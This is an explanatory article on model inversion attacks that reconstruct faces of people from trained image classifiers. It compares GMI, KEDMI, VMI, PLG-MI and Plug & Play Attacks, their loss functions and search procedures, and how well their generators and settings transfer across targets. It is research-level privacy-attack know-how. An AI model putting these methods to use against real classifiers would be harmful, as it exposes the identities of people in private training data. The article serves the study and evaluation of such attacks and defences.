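# Transferability of model inversion attacks across target classifiers

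## What model inversion is, and what can be reused from one classifier to the next

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct information about its training data. Most research concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a score for each class. In a face classifier each class is a person, so inverting a class means reconstructing that person's face. Preparing an attack takes data, computing time and tuning, so an attacker would like to reuse that work on other classifiers. How much of it still works on them is hard to say, partly because the preparation produces several different things that could be reused.

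### What the attacker has, and what comes out

*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a phone that unlocks by face recognition. Suppose someone steals the face classifier from a system like that, but not the photographs it was trained on or the names of the people in them. The thief can run the classifier on any picture and read the scores, and wants to know what the person behind output number 12 looks like. The stolen network is the target classifier, and the photographs that trained it are the private data. The thief can collect photographs of other people's faces from the internet to use as public data. Person 12 need not appear in the public data, because it is only used to learn how faces look in general.

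Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Model Inversion Attacks* that attacks mostly recover images typical of a class and almost never the training set itself. This is because a classifier needs only the features that set person 12 apart from everyone else, such as a jaw, a hairline or maybe a pair of glasses, and can drop the rest. The attack also looks only for an image with a high score for class 12, and many images that match no photograph have one. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a sketch artist. A sketch can identify somebody without copying any photograph, so the harm to privacy does not depend on a perfect match.

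Model inversion is easy to confuse with membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data and which shares the abbreviation MIA. Model stealing is different again: it copies what the classifier does and leaves the training data alone. (Some model inversion attacks do build a copy of the classifier first, as a step along the way.)

### From drug doses to faces

In the first model inversion attack, described in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) targeted a linear regression model that suggests a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's age, height, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knows the patient's dose and some background facts, and wants to infer a genetic marker. One of the targeted markers has only three variants, so the attacker can run the model with each one, compare the predicted dose with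 the real one, and weight the result by how common the variant is. This beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage points. It came within about 5 points of a model trained directly to predict the marker, and it worked somewhat better on patients in the training data than on patients outside it.

An attacker cannot try every possible photograph, because even a small grey-scale portrait has around ten thousand pixels, each with its own brightness. In 2015, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, therefore replaced enumeration with gradient descent. The attack starts from a blank image, computes how to change each pixel to raise the classifier's confidence that the image shows the chosen person, changes all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeats this up to 5,000 times.

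They tried it on three small networks trained on photographs of 40 people. Crowd workers saw each reconstruction next to five faces and had to pick the right person or answer that the person was not there. For the simplest network, which had no hidden layers, the workers were right 75% of the time, and the most skilled came close to 95%. The two networks with hidden layers gave fainter, blurrier faces, and workers were right less often, though still far more often than chance.

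The method fails on deep networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) tested it on three deep face classifiers, each trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities. Those classifiers assigned the resulting images to the right celebrity, but a separate classifier trained to recognise the same people got essentially none of them right, and to people the images looked like meaningless patterns.

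A deep network gives high scores to a huge number of pixel patterns, and hardly any of them are faces. Gradient descent on pixels stops at whichever one it reaches first. Such inputs are known as adversarial examples. Zhang, Jia and colleagues instead searched only among realistic faces, and a separate classifier then recognised the right person in 28% to 46% of cases, depending on the target network.

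### The general formula

Attacks on deep classifiers have kept this basic form ever since. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, still write it in much the same way:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L\big(T(G(z)),\, c\big) + \lambda\, R(z)$$

Here $c$ is the class under attack, person 12 in the example, and $T$ is the target classifier. $G$ is the generator, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent vector, into an image. The attacker trains $G$ on public data or downloads a pretrained one. $G$ usually comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which the generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real photographs.

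The classification loss $L$ is small when $T$ gives class $c$ a high score. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that score, which is about 4.6 for a score of 0.01 and about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. The prior term $R$ penalizes unrealistic images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Zhang, Jia and colleagues use the discriminator's output for $R$. Struppek and colleagues drop the term because, they argue, it keeps the images too close to the public data when they should move towards the private data. The image prior is whatever restricts the search to realistic images, either $G$ alone or $G$ together with $R$.

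The attack draws a random $z$, and $G$ turns it into a stranger's face. $T$ scores the face, and the attacker computes the loss and traces it back through both networks to see how each number in $z$ should change. The attacker then changes $z$ slightly in that direction, $G$ produces a slightly different face, and the cycle repeats. If the attack works, the face gradually comes to look like person 12. The search also involves far fewer numbers than a search over pixels. In the attack of Struppek and colleagues, $z$ comes down to 512 adjustable numbers, while a colour image at the size their classifiers take has about 150,000.

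An attacker who wants a new target may have to change more than $T$, even though $T$ occurs in only one place in the formula. Some attacks use $T$ while training $G$, so the generator is already fitted to one classifier before the search begins. A loss or step size that suits one classifier's scores may also work badly with another's.

How much of the formula an attacker can compute depends on their access to $T$. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of model inversion attacks, groups these attacks by three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights of $T$ and can compute gradients, so the procedure works as described. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the confidence scores, which are enough to compute the loss but not its gradient, and has to find good directions by trial and error, for instance with a genetic algorithm. With label-only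 access, the attacker sees only which class $T$ predicts and can't compute even the loss.

In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried approximating gradients from scores alone. This worked for their simplest network, but they estimated that a single reconstruction from either of the other two would take 50 to 80 days.

### The usual datasets and measurements

The same few image collections turn up in nearly all of this research.

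| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | Cropped faces of 530 actors and actresses | Private data |
| CelebA | 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, from which attack studies often take 1,000 people | Private data |
| FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) | 70,000 sharp portraits from the photo site Flickr, showing the whole head and some background | Public data |
| MetFaces | 1,336 faces from works of art | Public data |
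| Stanford Dogs | 20,580 photographs of 120 dog breeds | Private data |

Researchers use Stanford Dogs to test whether an attack works on images other than faces, with AFHQ Dogs, a set of frontal dog portraits, as the public data. A dataset can also have a different role from the one listed in the table. Zhang, Jia and colleagues split CelebA into two halves with different people in each, and used one as private data and the other as public. This makes the attack easier because both halves have the same style. Attacking a FaceScrub classifier with a generator trained on FFHQ is harder, because the generator produces hair, clothing and background that are mostly cropped out of the private images. This kind of mismatch between public and private data is called a distribution shift.

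The main measure of success is *attack accuracy*. The researcher trains a separate classifier, the evaluation model, on the same private data as the target, and counts the share of reconstructions that it assigns to the attacked class. A looser version, top-5 accuracy, counts a reconstruction if the right class is among the evaluation model's five highest scores. Guessing at random among the 530 people in FaceScrub would give about 0.2%. The evaluation model has to be a different network from the target because, as the pixel attack showed, a target will happily score its own adversarial examples as faces. (A different network helps, but Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that evaluation models also accept many images that don't look like the person.)

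*Feature distance* measures how close a reconstruction is to the real photographs. The second-to-last layer of a recognition network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, which should be similar for photographs of the same person. Struppek and colleagues measure the distance from each reconstruction to the training photograph of that person with the nearest features, then average these distances. They do this with the evaluation model and again with FaceNet, a face recognition network trained on other photographs. For comparison, two FaceScrub photographs of the same person are on average 0.63 apart in FaceNet's features. Zhang, Jia and colleagues use "feature distance" to mean the distance to the centre of the class, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

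The *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) compares whole sets of images instead of individual faces. The researcher runs both sets through a network called Inception-v3, trained on general photographs, and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of its features. Then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

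The first part of the FID grows when the two sets differ on average, and the second when they vary in different ways. Two identical sets have an FID of zero. Researchers mostly use it to compare reconstructions with private data, but it also measures distribution shift. Struppek and colleagues measured an FID of 21.5 between FaceScrub and CelebA, 77.9 between FFHQ and FaceScrub, and 104.3 between MetFaces and FaceScrub. By this measure, the two private sets, FaceScrub and CelebA, are much closer to each other than either is to the public ones.

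### Three things that may transfer

When a paper reports that an attack "transfers", it can mean any of three things. *Prior reuse* is attacking a new target classifier without retraining the generator. *Settings reuse* is attacking a new target classifier with the same loss, image transformations, step size and number of steps. *Cross-model recognition* is when the attacker optimises an image against one classifier and another classifier assigns it to the same class. Attack accuracy in effect measures cross-model recognition, with the evaluation model as the second classifier.

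An attack can have one of these without the others. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) ran the attack of Struppek and colleagues, with its published settings, against several FaceScrub classifiers of the same architecture. Attack accuracy was 82.3% against a classifier with no defence and 10.5% against one trained with negative label smoothing, a defence that weakens the gradients the attack relies on by altering the training labels.

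Smith and colleagues then raised attack accuracy on the defended classifier to 69.2% by replacing the loss and making the initial step size ten times larger, without changing the generator or the classifier. The two earlier numbers alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the attack doesn't transfer to the defended classifier, or that the generator can't produce the right faces for it.

The generator was therefore adequate and could be reused as a prior, but the published settings could not be reused. Cross-model recognition was poor or good depending on which settings produced the images. The same changes also helped against the undefended classifier, but only raised attack accuracy from 82.3% to 96.9%. The published settings were already close to good enough there, and there was no way to tell from the 82.3% that they would be so far off for the defended classifier.

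## GMI, KEDMI and VMI: from a general prior to one fitted to each target

Struppek and colleagues can attack many classifiers with one generator because they train it without using any of them. Most of the first attacks to improve on that of Zhang, Jia and colleagues instead adapted more of the attack to the target classifier, which raised attack accuracy but left more to redo for the next target.

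A prior is *target-independent* if the attacker can train it without the target classifier. Struppek and colleagues use the term for a generator trained only on images from the right domain, such as faces. Training a *target-specific* prior uses the target's scores or features.

### GMI: train on public data, then search

Zhang, Jia and colleagues called their attack generative model inversion (GMI). It has two stages, and the first trains a GAN on public data:

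$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

Here $x$ is a public photograph and $z$ is a random latent vector. The discriminator $D$ learns to give real photographs higher scores than generated ones, and the generator $G$ learns to close the gap. The target classifier $T$ does not appear in this formula.

In the second stage $G$ and $D$ stay fixed, and the attacker searches for a latent vector:

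$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; -D(G(z)) - \lambda \log T_c(G(z))$$

These are the prior term and the cross-entropy loss from the general formula, where $T_c$ is the target's score for class $c$. Here $\lambda$ multiplies the classification loss instead of the prior term, so $\lambda = 100$ gives the classification loss 100 times the weight of the prior term. The search takes 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest classification loss. Since only this stage uses $T$, attacking a new target requires a new search but not a new GAN.

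The gradient in this search comes from the same kind of classifier that misled the pixel attack, so it isn't obvious why adding a generator should help so much. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain it with the chain rule:

$$\nabla_z L = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x L$$

The matrix $J_G(z)$ describes how each pixel changes when each number in $z$ changes. Multiplying the pixel gradient by its transpose removes any part that small changes in $z$ can't produce. Peng and colleagues found that in normally trained classifiers the pixel gradient often points far from the directions in which the generator can change the image, so this step often removes much of the gradient. Because this filter depends only on $G$, an attacker can use it against any face classifier.

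The published version of GMI is a little less reusable than the two formulas suggest. Zhang, Jia and colleagues also reward the generator, during training, for a diversity term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\lVert F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2)) \rVert}{\lVert z_1 - z_2 \rVert}\right]$$

$F$ stands for the target's features. If two latent vectors gave faces with nearly the same features, the search could not use the target to choose between them. The diversity term prevents this, but it also ties the generator to one target. To attack several architectures without retraining, the researchers dropped the term and used one GAN for all of them. So only GMI without the diversity term has a strictly target-independent prior.

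### KEDMI: the target helps to train the generator

Chen, Kahla and colleagues introduced KEDMI in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021). They argued that GMI leaves information unused. An attacker can also run the target on the public photographs, and the scores show which of them have features that the target associates with the private classes. A generator trained with those scores should keep these features and model others in less detail.

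Handwritten digits illustrate the problem with GMI's general prior. The target classifies the digits 0 to 4, and the public data contains only 5 to 9. When GMI attacks the class "0", it tends to produce a 6. The target classifies this 6 as a 0 because it has no output for a 6, but an evaluation model trained on all ten digits does not. KEDMI produced a recognisable 0 from the same public data.

The attacker first runs $T$ on every public image and stores the soft label, which is the full list of scores. If $T$ recognises $K$ people, the discriminator gets $K+1$ outputs, one for each person and one for generated images. Its loss is

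$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x) \log p_D(k \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) - \mathbb{E}_z \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

The sum trains the discriminator to reproduce the target's scores $T_k(x)$ on public photographs. The other two terms are the usual contest between real and generated images, with $D(x)$ now the probability that $x$ is real. The generator then minimises

$$L_G = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_x f(x) - \mathbb{E}_z f(G(z)) \big\rVert^2 + \lambda_h H$$

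where $f$ is the output of an intermediate layer of the discriminator. The first term makes generated images resemble public ones in those features, on average. $H$ is the entropy of the target's scores on generated images, which is low when the target is confident. A classifier is usually confident about its own training images, so low entropy should bring the generated images closer to the private data. The target therefore affects the generator indirectly through the discriminator and directly through $H$.

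KEDMI also changes the search. It learns a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ of latent vectors for each class:

$$\min_{\mu, \sigma} \; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[-\log D(G(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)) - \lambda \log T_c(G(\mu + \sigma\epsilon))\big]$$

The two terms serve the same purposes as in GMI, but are averaged over random noise $\epsilon$. Many photographs can show the same person, so each draw of $\epsilon$ should give another plausible picture of that person.

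Chen and colleagues tested these changes separately on a VGG16 network trained on CelebA. GMI's attack accuracy was 21%. Training the generator with soft labels and the entropy term raised it to 43%, while learning a mean and spread with an ordinary generator raised it to 47%. All the changes together gave 72%. So about half of KEDMI's gain did not require fitting the generator to the target, and fitting it added another 25 points.

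### VMI: one generator, and a distribution for every class

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, started from a probabilistic question: given the classifier, what is the distribution of images of person $c$? Variational inference answers such questions by choosing a manageable distribution $q$ and moving it as close as possible to the true one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By Bayes' rule,

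$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x \mid c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log p(c \mid x)] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x) \,\|\, p(x)\big) + \log p(c)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$ and drops out. The attacker knows neither $p(c \mid x)$ nor the distribution $p(x)$ of the private images, so VMI uses the target's score for the first and a generator trained on public data for the second. Moving the problem into latent vectors gives the objective

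$$\min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[-\log T_c(G(z))\big] + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the classification loss, averaged over $q$. The second keeps $q$ near the standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, from which the generator drew its latent vectors during training. With $\gamma = 0$, the best $q$ puts all its mass on the latent vector whose image scores highest. With $\gamma = 1$, the best $q$ is the Bayesian posterior. With a very large $\gamma$, the classifier has almost no effect and the attack samples random faces.

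Replacing $p(x)$ requires the private images to lie close to images that $G$ can produce, though some kinds of face may be more frequent in the private data than in the public data. Wang and colleagues call this the *common generator* assumption. Reusing a prior requires the assumption to hold for every new target.

The objective also exposes a weakness in KEDMI. Nothing in KEDMI's search rewards spread, so in theory $\sigma$ shrinks to zero and the learned distribution collapses to one point. In VMI the KL term prevents this. For one latent number it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. (KEDMI's sampling may still help, because it averages the loss over nearby latent vectors. Zhou and colleagues describe how Peng and colleagues improved several attacks by averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of an image.)

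For faces, VMI uses StyleGAN, a generator that accepts a separate latent vector at each layer. Early layers mostly control the features of the face, and later ones control things like lighting. For each person it attacks, VMI learns a separate distribution for each layer's vector. This distribution is either a Gaussian or a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network that turns Gaussian noise into a more complicated distribution. The generator for 64-by-64-pixel faces has ten layers, so attacking all 1,000 people in a CelebA classifier with flows requires training 10,000 small networks.

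VMI's prior is therefore strictly independent of the target, because training the generator does not involve $T$. The class distributions take a lot of computation to fit, and the attacker can't reuse them for another target. Once a distribution is fitted, though, the attacker can draw any number of images from it, while GMI needs a new search for each image.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-34 trained on CelebA. Replacing an older, simpler type of GAN with StyleGAN, a better target-independent generator, raised the best accuracy from 37% to 58%. With StyleGAN and Gaussian distributions, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 made the images more varied but reduced attack accuracy from 57% to 23%.

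### PLG-MI: the target labels the public data

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended KEDMI's idea in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*. They argue that KEDMI's generator still mixes all the classes together, so a search for one person has to pass through other people's features. Their method, PLG-MI, gives each class its own region of the search space.

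The attacker runs the target on all the public images. For each private class $k$, the attacker picks the 30 images with the highest score for $k$ and gives them the pseudo-label $k$. None of them shows the right person, but if person $k$ is a young white man with blond hair, most of the 30 will show people who look roughly like that. These images then train a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a label as well as a latent vector. The generator's loss is

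$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[D(G(z, k), k)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{inv}}\big(T(A(G(z, k))), k\big)\big]$$

The first term rewards images that the discriminator accepts as real examples of label $k$. The second, weighted by $\alpha = 0.2$, rewards images that the target assigns to class $k$ even after a random transformation $A$, such as a crop or a rotation. The method uses the target twice before the search starts, first to choose the images and then to train the generator on them.

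The search fixes the label to the attacked class and adjusts only $z$, adding up the loss over two randomly transformed copies of the image. PLG-MI also replaces cross-entropy with a max-margin loss:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = -l_c + \max_{j \neq c} l_j$$

Here $l_c$ is the target's raw output for class $c$, before conversion to a probability. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to $l_c$ is $p_c - 1$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. At $p_c = 0.99$ the gradient is only $-0.01$, so the search nearly stops even if the face is wrong. With the max-margin loss, the gradient stays at $-1$. This loss would work with any generator, so not all of PLG-MI's improvement comes from fitting the prior.

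### The results against different architectures

The GMI, KEDMI and PLG-MI papers all report attacks on two general image architectures, VGG16 and ResNet-152, and on face.evoLVe, which is designed for face recognition. The targets recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, and the public data consists of images of other people from CelebA. The table gives attack accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Reported by | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | face.evoLVe |
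|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | Zhang, Jia and colleagues | 28 | 44 | 46 |
| GMI | Chen and colleagues | 21 | 32 | 31 |
| KEDMI | Chen and colleagues | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| GMI | Yuan and colleagues | 21 | 31 | 29 |
| KEDMI | Yuan and colleagues | 63 | 74 | 74 |
| PLG-MI | Yuan and colleagues | 97 | 100 | 99 |

An attack tends to score lower in its competitors' papers than in its own. Part of the gap for GMI may come from how the five attempts were scored, since Zhang, Jia and colleagues kept the best one, as judged by the target, while Chen and colleagues averaged over all five. Wang and colleagues got only 7% from their own version of GMI on the ResNet-34, and they attributed the discrepancy to possible differences in data, target and tuning. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers, though the researchers still had more reason to tune their own attack than its competitors.

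VGG16 has the lowest score in every row. This may be because less information can be recovered from it, rather than because the attacks transfer badly to it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues proved a related theorem. They measure how much the sensitive features raise a model's log-probability for the correct class. If this gain is larger for one model than for another in every case, the best reconstruction from the first model is closer to the true distribution, provided the attacker has a good estimate of the prior.

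In the VMI experiments, too, attacks succeeded more often against more accurate targets. Besides the ResNet-34, Wang and colleagues attacked a VGG network and ArcFace-NC, a face recogniser pretrained on a large collection of other photographs. The VGG network classified 62.1% of unseen photographs correctly, the ResNet-34 69.0% and ArcFace-NC 96.1%. VMI with StyleGAN and flows reached attack accuracies of 33%, 58% and 90% against them, respectively. GMI was far weaker, but its accuracy rose in the same order, from 4% to 7% to 21%. The 90% may be somewhat inflated, because ArcFace-NC and the evaluation model both used pretrained networks from the same public code repository.

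The usual CelebA split is also an easy setting. In Chen and colleagues' tests against VGG16, KEDMI's accuracy fell from 72% to 36% when FFHQ replaced CelebA as the public data, and to 13% with FaceScrub. GMI got 15% and 3%. Using the target during training helped in both cases, but it did not make up for unsuitable public data. It may even make the attack worse, since a generator fitted to the target can also learn the target's mistakes. Struppek and colleagues suspect this is why KEDMI did worse than GMI in their comparison.

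### Reusing a fitted generator

An attacker might hold several classifiers of the same people and use them to check each other's reconstructions. Training a GAN for each would be slow, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether a generator fitted to one architecture works on the others. They used FaceScrub as public data and CelebA as private data. The table shows PLG-MI's attack accuracy in percent.

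| Generator fitted to | Attack on VGG16 | Attack on face.evoLVe | Attack on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55 | 76 | 81 |
| face.evoLVe | 54 | 57 | 71 |
| ResNet-152 | 57 | 68 | 68 |

The highest number in each column is never on the diagonal, so the generator does not have to match the network under attack. The generator fitted to VGG16 did 13 points better on ResNet-152 than ResNet-152's own generator. Using some classifier of these people during training still seems to matter a lot, because GMI, which did not use one, got only 2% to 4% on the same three targets. KEDMI stayed between 5% and 15% whichever generator it used, so its results provide little evidence about reuse.

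The most natural explanation is that PLG-MI's generator learns about the 1,000 people and hardly anything about the particular network. All three targets had learned the same people from the same photographs. A generator trained with a different target may even have an advantage, because the final image then has to suit two networks, and a pattern that fools one often won't fool the other. Yuan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with it. When they attacked all three of their targets at once by combining the losses, KEDMI reached 95%, compared with 81% for the best single target, and GMI rose from 32% to 67%.

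So "target-specific" covers dependence on the network and on the list of people it recognises. PLG-MI's generator still worked with a new network, but there is no reason to expect it to work with a new list. If output 12 now stands for a different person, everything the generator learned under label 12 is about the wrong person. The attacker then has to score the public images again, choose new pseudo-labels and train a new GAN before starting the search. KEDMI has the same problem, because its soft labels and the discriminator's outputs refer to particular people.

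For a new target classifier, GMI without the diversity term can reuse its generator and repeat only the search, even if the classifier identifies different people. VMI also reuses its generator but has to fit every class distribution again, which Struppek and colleagues timed at between 35 minutes and two hours per class.

Diffusion models, a newer type of image generator than GANs, can also be fitted to the target. Zhou and colleagues list a 2024 attack, Diff-MI, that trains a conditional diffusion model for each target. Yuan and colleagues defend training a generator for the task on the grounds that public pretrained ones do not exist for every kind of private data, and they give disease diagnosis as an example. That is a good reason to train a generator on public X-rays but a weaker reason to train it with the target's help, since a target-independent X-ray generator would also fill the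 gap and could be reused for other classifiers.

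## Plug and Play Attacks: one generator against many classifiers

Struppek and colleagues built their attack around a generator that the attacker can download. Their 2022 paper presents the generator as suitable for a wide range of classifiers, "requiring only minor adjustments to the attack". If that holds, the attacker can switch to a new target without a new GAN or much new tuning, and so gets prior reuse and most of settings reuse. Later papers usually call the attack PPA, short for Plug and Play Attack.

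### What a reusable generator has to produce

The argument for using a downloaded generator rests on the distinction between how a photograph looks and the features that identify the person in it. FFHQ and FaceScrub differ in framing and background, but images from both show the distance between the eyes, the wrinkles and the hair colour. Struppek and colleagues define an ideal attack as one in which the generated faces vary in the same identifying features as the private ones, though the images can otherwise look quite different.

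This requirement is weaker than VMI's common generator assumption, because the generator doesn't have to be able to produce the private images themselves. A generator trained on FFHQ always adds a background, so it probably can't reproduce any FaceScrub photograph, but it may still be able to produce a new portrait of the person shown.

They dropped the discriminator for the same reason, because it pulls the images towards the public data. When they put it back into the loss with a weight of 0.1, fewer images showed the right person, and attack accuracy against one FaceScrub classifier fell from 93.95% to 79.43%. The FID improved slightly, from 46.3 to 45.6, which means the images as a set were a little closer to the private photographs.

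### From 2,000 strangers to 50 portraits

PPA usually uses StyleGAN2 as its generator, which makes an image in two steps. A mapping network turns the random latent vector $z$ into a second vector $w$, and a synthesis network turns $w$ into an image. The attack adjusts $w$ because features such as hair colour and glasses are less entangled there, so the search can change one without disturbing the rest. Unlike VMI, PPA gives every layer of the generator the same vector, so it has only 512 numbers to adjust.

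To attack a FaceScrub classifier, the attacker first draws 2,000 random vectors $z$, from which the generator makes 2,000 faces of people who don't exist. A standard StyleGAN setting called truncation pulls each $w$ halfway towards the average, which makes the faces cleaner but less varied. The attacker crops each 1,024-pixel-wide image to its central 800 by 800 pixels, shrinks it to the target's input size of 224 pixels, and averages the target's scores for the image and its mirror image. For each person in the classifier, the 200 faces with the highest average score for that person become the starting points. The same 2,000 faces are used for all 530 people, so this stage takes 4,000 runs of the classifier.

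The second stage optimises each starting vector for 50 steps. At every step, the generator makes an image, and the attacker crops and shrinks it as before. The attacker then cuts out a random square covering 90% to 100% of the area, scales it up to 224 pixels and feeds it to the target. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to update $w$. Because the square moves at every step, a pixel pattern that fools the network only in one exact position soon stops working.

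After 50 steps, the target gives nearly all 200 images a score close to 1, including those that look nothing like the person. Struppek and colleagues illustrated this by deliberately producing three bad reconstructions of one FaceScrub actor. They left out the cropping for one, used cross-entropy for another and set too large a step size for the third. The target scored all three near 1.0, so an attacker who doesn't know the actor's face could not have told them from good ones.

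So the third stage tests how well each score holds up. The attacker cuts 100 random patches from each image, scales them to the input size and averages the target's scores:

$$s(w) = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} T_c\big(A_i(G(w))\big)$$

Here $G$ is the synthesis network and $A_i$ is the $i$-th random crop, which covers 50% to 90% of the image and can be slightly wider or taller than a square. The attack returns the 50 images with the highest $s(w)$. For the three bad reconstructions, the average fell almost to zero.

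The idea comes from research on membership inference, which found that a classifier's predictions change less under such transformations for images it was trained on. The crops have to be harsher than those in the second stage because the search may already have adapted an image to the milder ones. Struppek and colleagues also tried ranking images by their resistance to random noise or adversarial changes, but neither method improved on cropping, and both took more computation.

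### The Poincaré loss

PLG-MI's max-margin loss was a later answer to a problem with cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes as the target's score approaches 1. Struppek and colleagues had dealt with it by borrowing a loss from work on adversarial examples, the distance between two points in a curved space known as the Poincaré ball:

$$L = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\lVert u - v \rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u \rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v \rVert^2)}\right), \qquad u = \frac{o}{\lVert o \rVert_1}$$

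The vector $o$ holds the target's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, and $\lVert o \rVert_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. The vector $v$ has 0.9999 in the position of the attacked class and 0 everywhere else. If that entry were exactly 1, $v$ would lie on the edge of the ball, where the denominator is zero and the distance is infinite.

Unlike cross-entropy, the Poincaré loss can keep changing the face long after the target classifier gives it a high score. Suppose a classifier of 530 people gives every class an output of 1, so that person 12 has a score of about 0.2%. Raising only person 12's output to 20 increases the score to 99.9997%, and the cross-entropy gradient for that output shrinks more than 300,000-fold. But the entry for person 12 in $u$ rises only from 0.002 to 0.036, because the other 529 outputs still make up most of the total. The Poincaré loss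 falls from 9.90 to 9.83, and its gradient shrinks by about 7%.

This may also be why Yuan and colleagues found that the Poincaré loss barely changed during an attack, which makes the search's progress hard to judge. In their comparison, the gradient of the max-margin loss stayed steadier than that of the Poincaré loss. The raw output for the attacked class also kept rising with the max-margin loss, but levelled off with the other two losses.

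Struppek and colleagues compared cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss on ten people, using one starting face for each. Both losses led to high scores. The Poincaré loss changed a badly chosen starting face a lot, while cross-entropy left most of its features in place.

Vanishing gradients may not explain all of this. PPA uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't necessarily mean a small step. When the researchers tried larger steps with cross-entropy, some faces still changed no more than before and others became unrealistic, so they concluded that cross-entropy needs separate tuning for different starting points. That would make it a poor choice for anyone reusing settings, although Smith and colleagues later got better results from cross-entropy with a step size ten times larger.

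### Thirteen face classifiers

The main evidence for reuse comes from Struppek and colleagues, who attacked 13 FaceScrub classifiers from three architecture families with the same downloaded FFHQ generator. They also kept the crop, loss, step size and number of steps the same, so the attacks test whether both the prior and the settings can be reused. In the table, test accuracy is the share of unseen real photographs that the target classifies correctly.

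| Target classifier | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.22 | 95.48 |
| ResNet-34 | 94.75 | 95.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.88 | 89.56 |
| ResNet-101 | 93.35 | 91.37 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.74 | 92.73 |
| ResNeSt-50 | 95.86 | 93.03 |
| ResNeSt-101 | 95.38 | 93.95 |
| ResNeSt-200 | 95.56 | 90.82 |
| ResNeSt-269 | 94.61 | 89.98 |
| DenseNet-121 | 95.54 | 95.13 |
| DenseNet-161 | 94.22 | 91.49 |
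| DenseNet-169 | 95.49 | 95.33 |
| DenseNet-201 | 95.17 | 93.81 |

The hardest and easiest targets are only 6 points apart, and top-5 accuracy is above 98% for every target. More accurate targets generally yielded somewhat better reconstructions, as in the VMI experiments, but the correlation is weak. ResNet-18, the smallest ResNet, was the easiest target, although eight others classified real photographs more accurately.

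The distances in FaceNet's features are also close together, between 0.68 and 0.73. Comparing them with the average of 0.63 between two FaceScrub photographs of the same person makes the attack look better than it is, because a reconstruction's distance is measured to the nearest private photograph of the person, while 0.63 is an average over all pairs. The distance between real photographs would be below 0.63 if it were also measured to the nearest one.

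### Other people, other public data and dogs

Struppek and colleagues then took one architecture from each family and changed the private data, the generator or both. The table gives attack accuracy in percent.

| Private data | Generator trained on | ResNeSt-101 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 93.95 | 92.73 | 95.33 |
| FaceScrub | MetFaces | 75.04 | 73.07 | 79.83 |
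| CelebA | FFHQ | 82.96 | 80.61 | 73.14 |
| CelebA | MetFaces | 37.14 | 39.61 | 30.90 |
| Stanford Dogs | AFHQ Dogs | 91.90 | 94.98 | 93.72 |

The generator used on FaceScrub also worked on CelebA classifiers of 1,000 different people, though its results were 11 to 22 points lower. KEDMI and PLG-MI would have needed a new GAN for these classifiers. No architecture was consistently the easiest to attack, since DenseNet-169 was the easiest of the three targets on FaceScrub and the hardest on CelebA.

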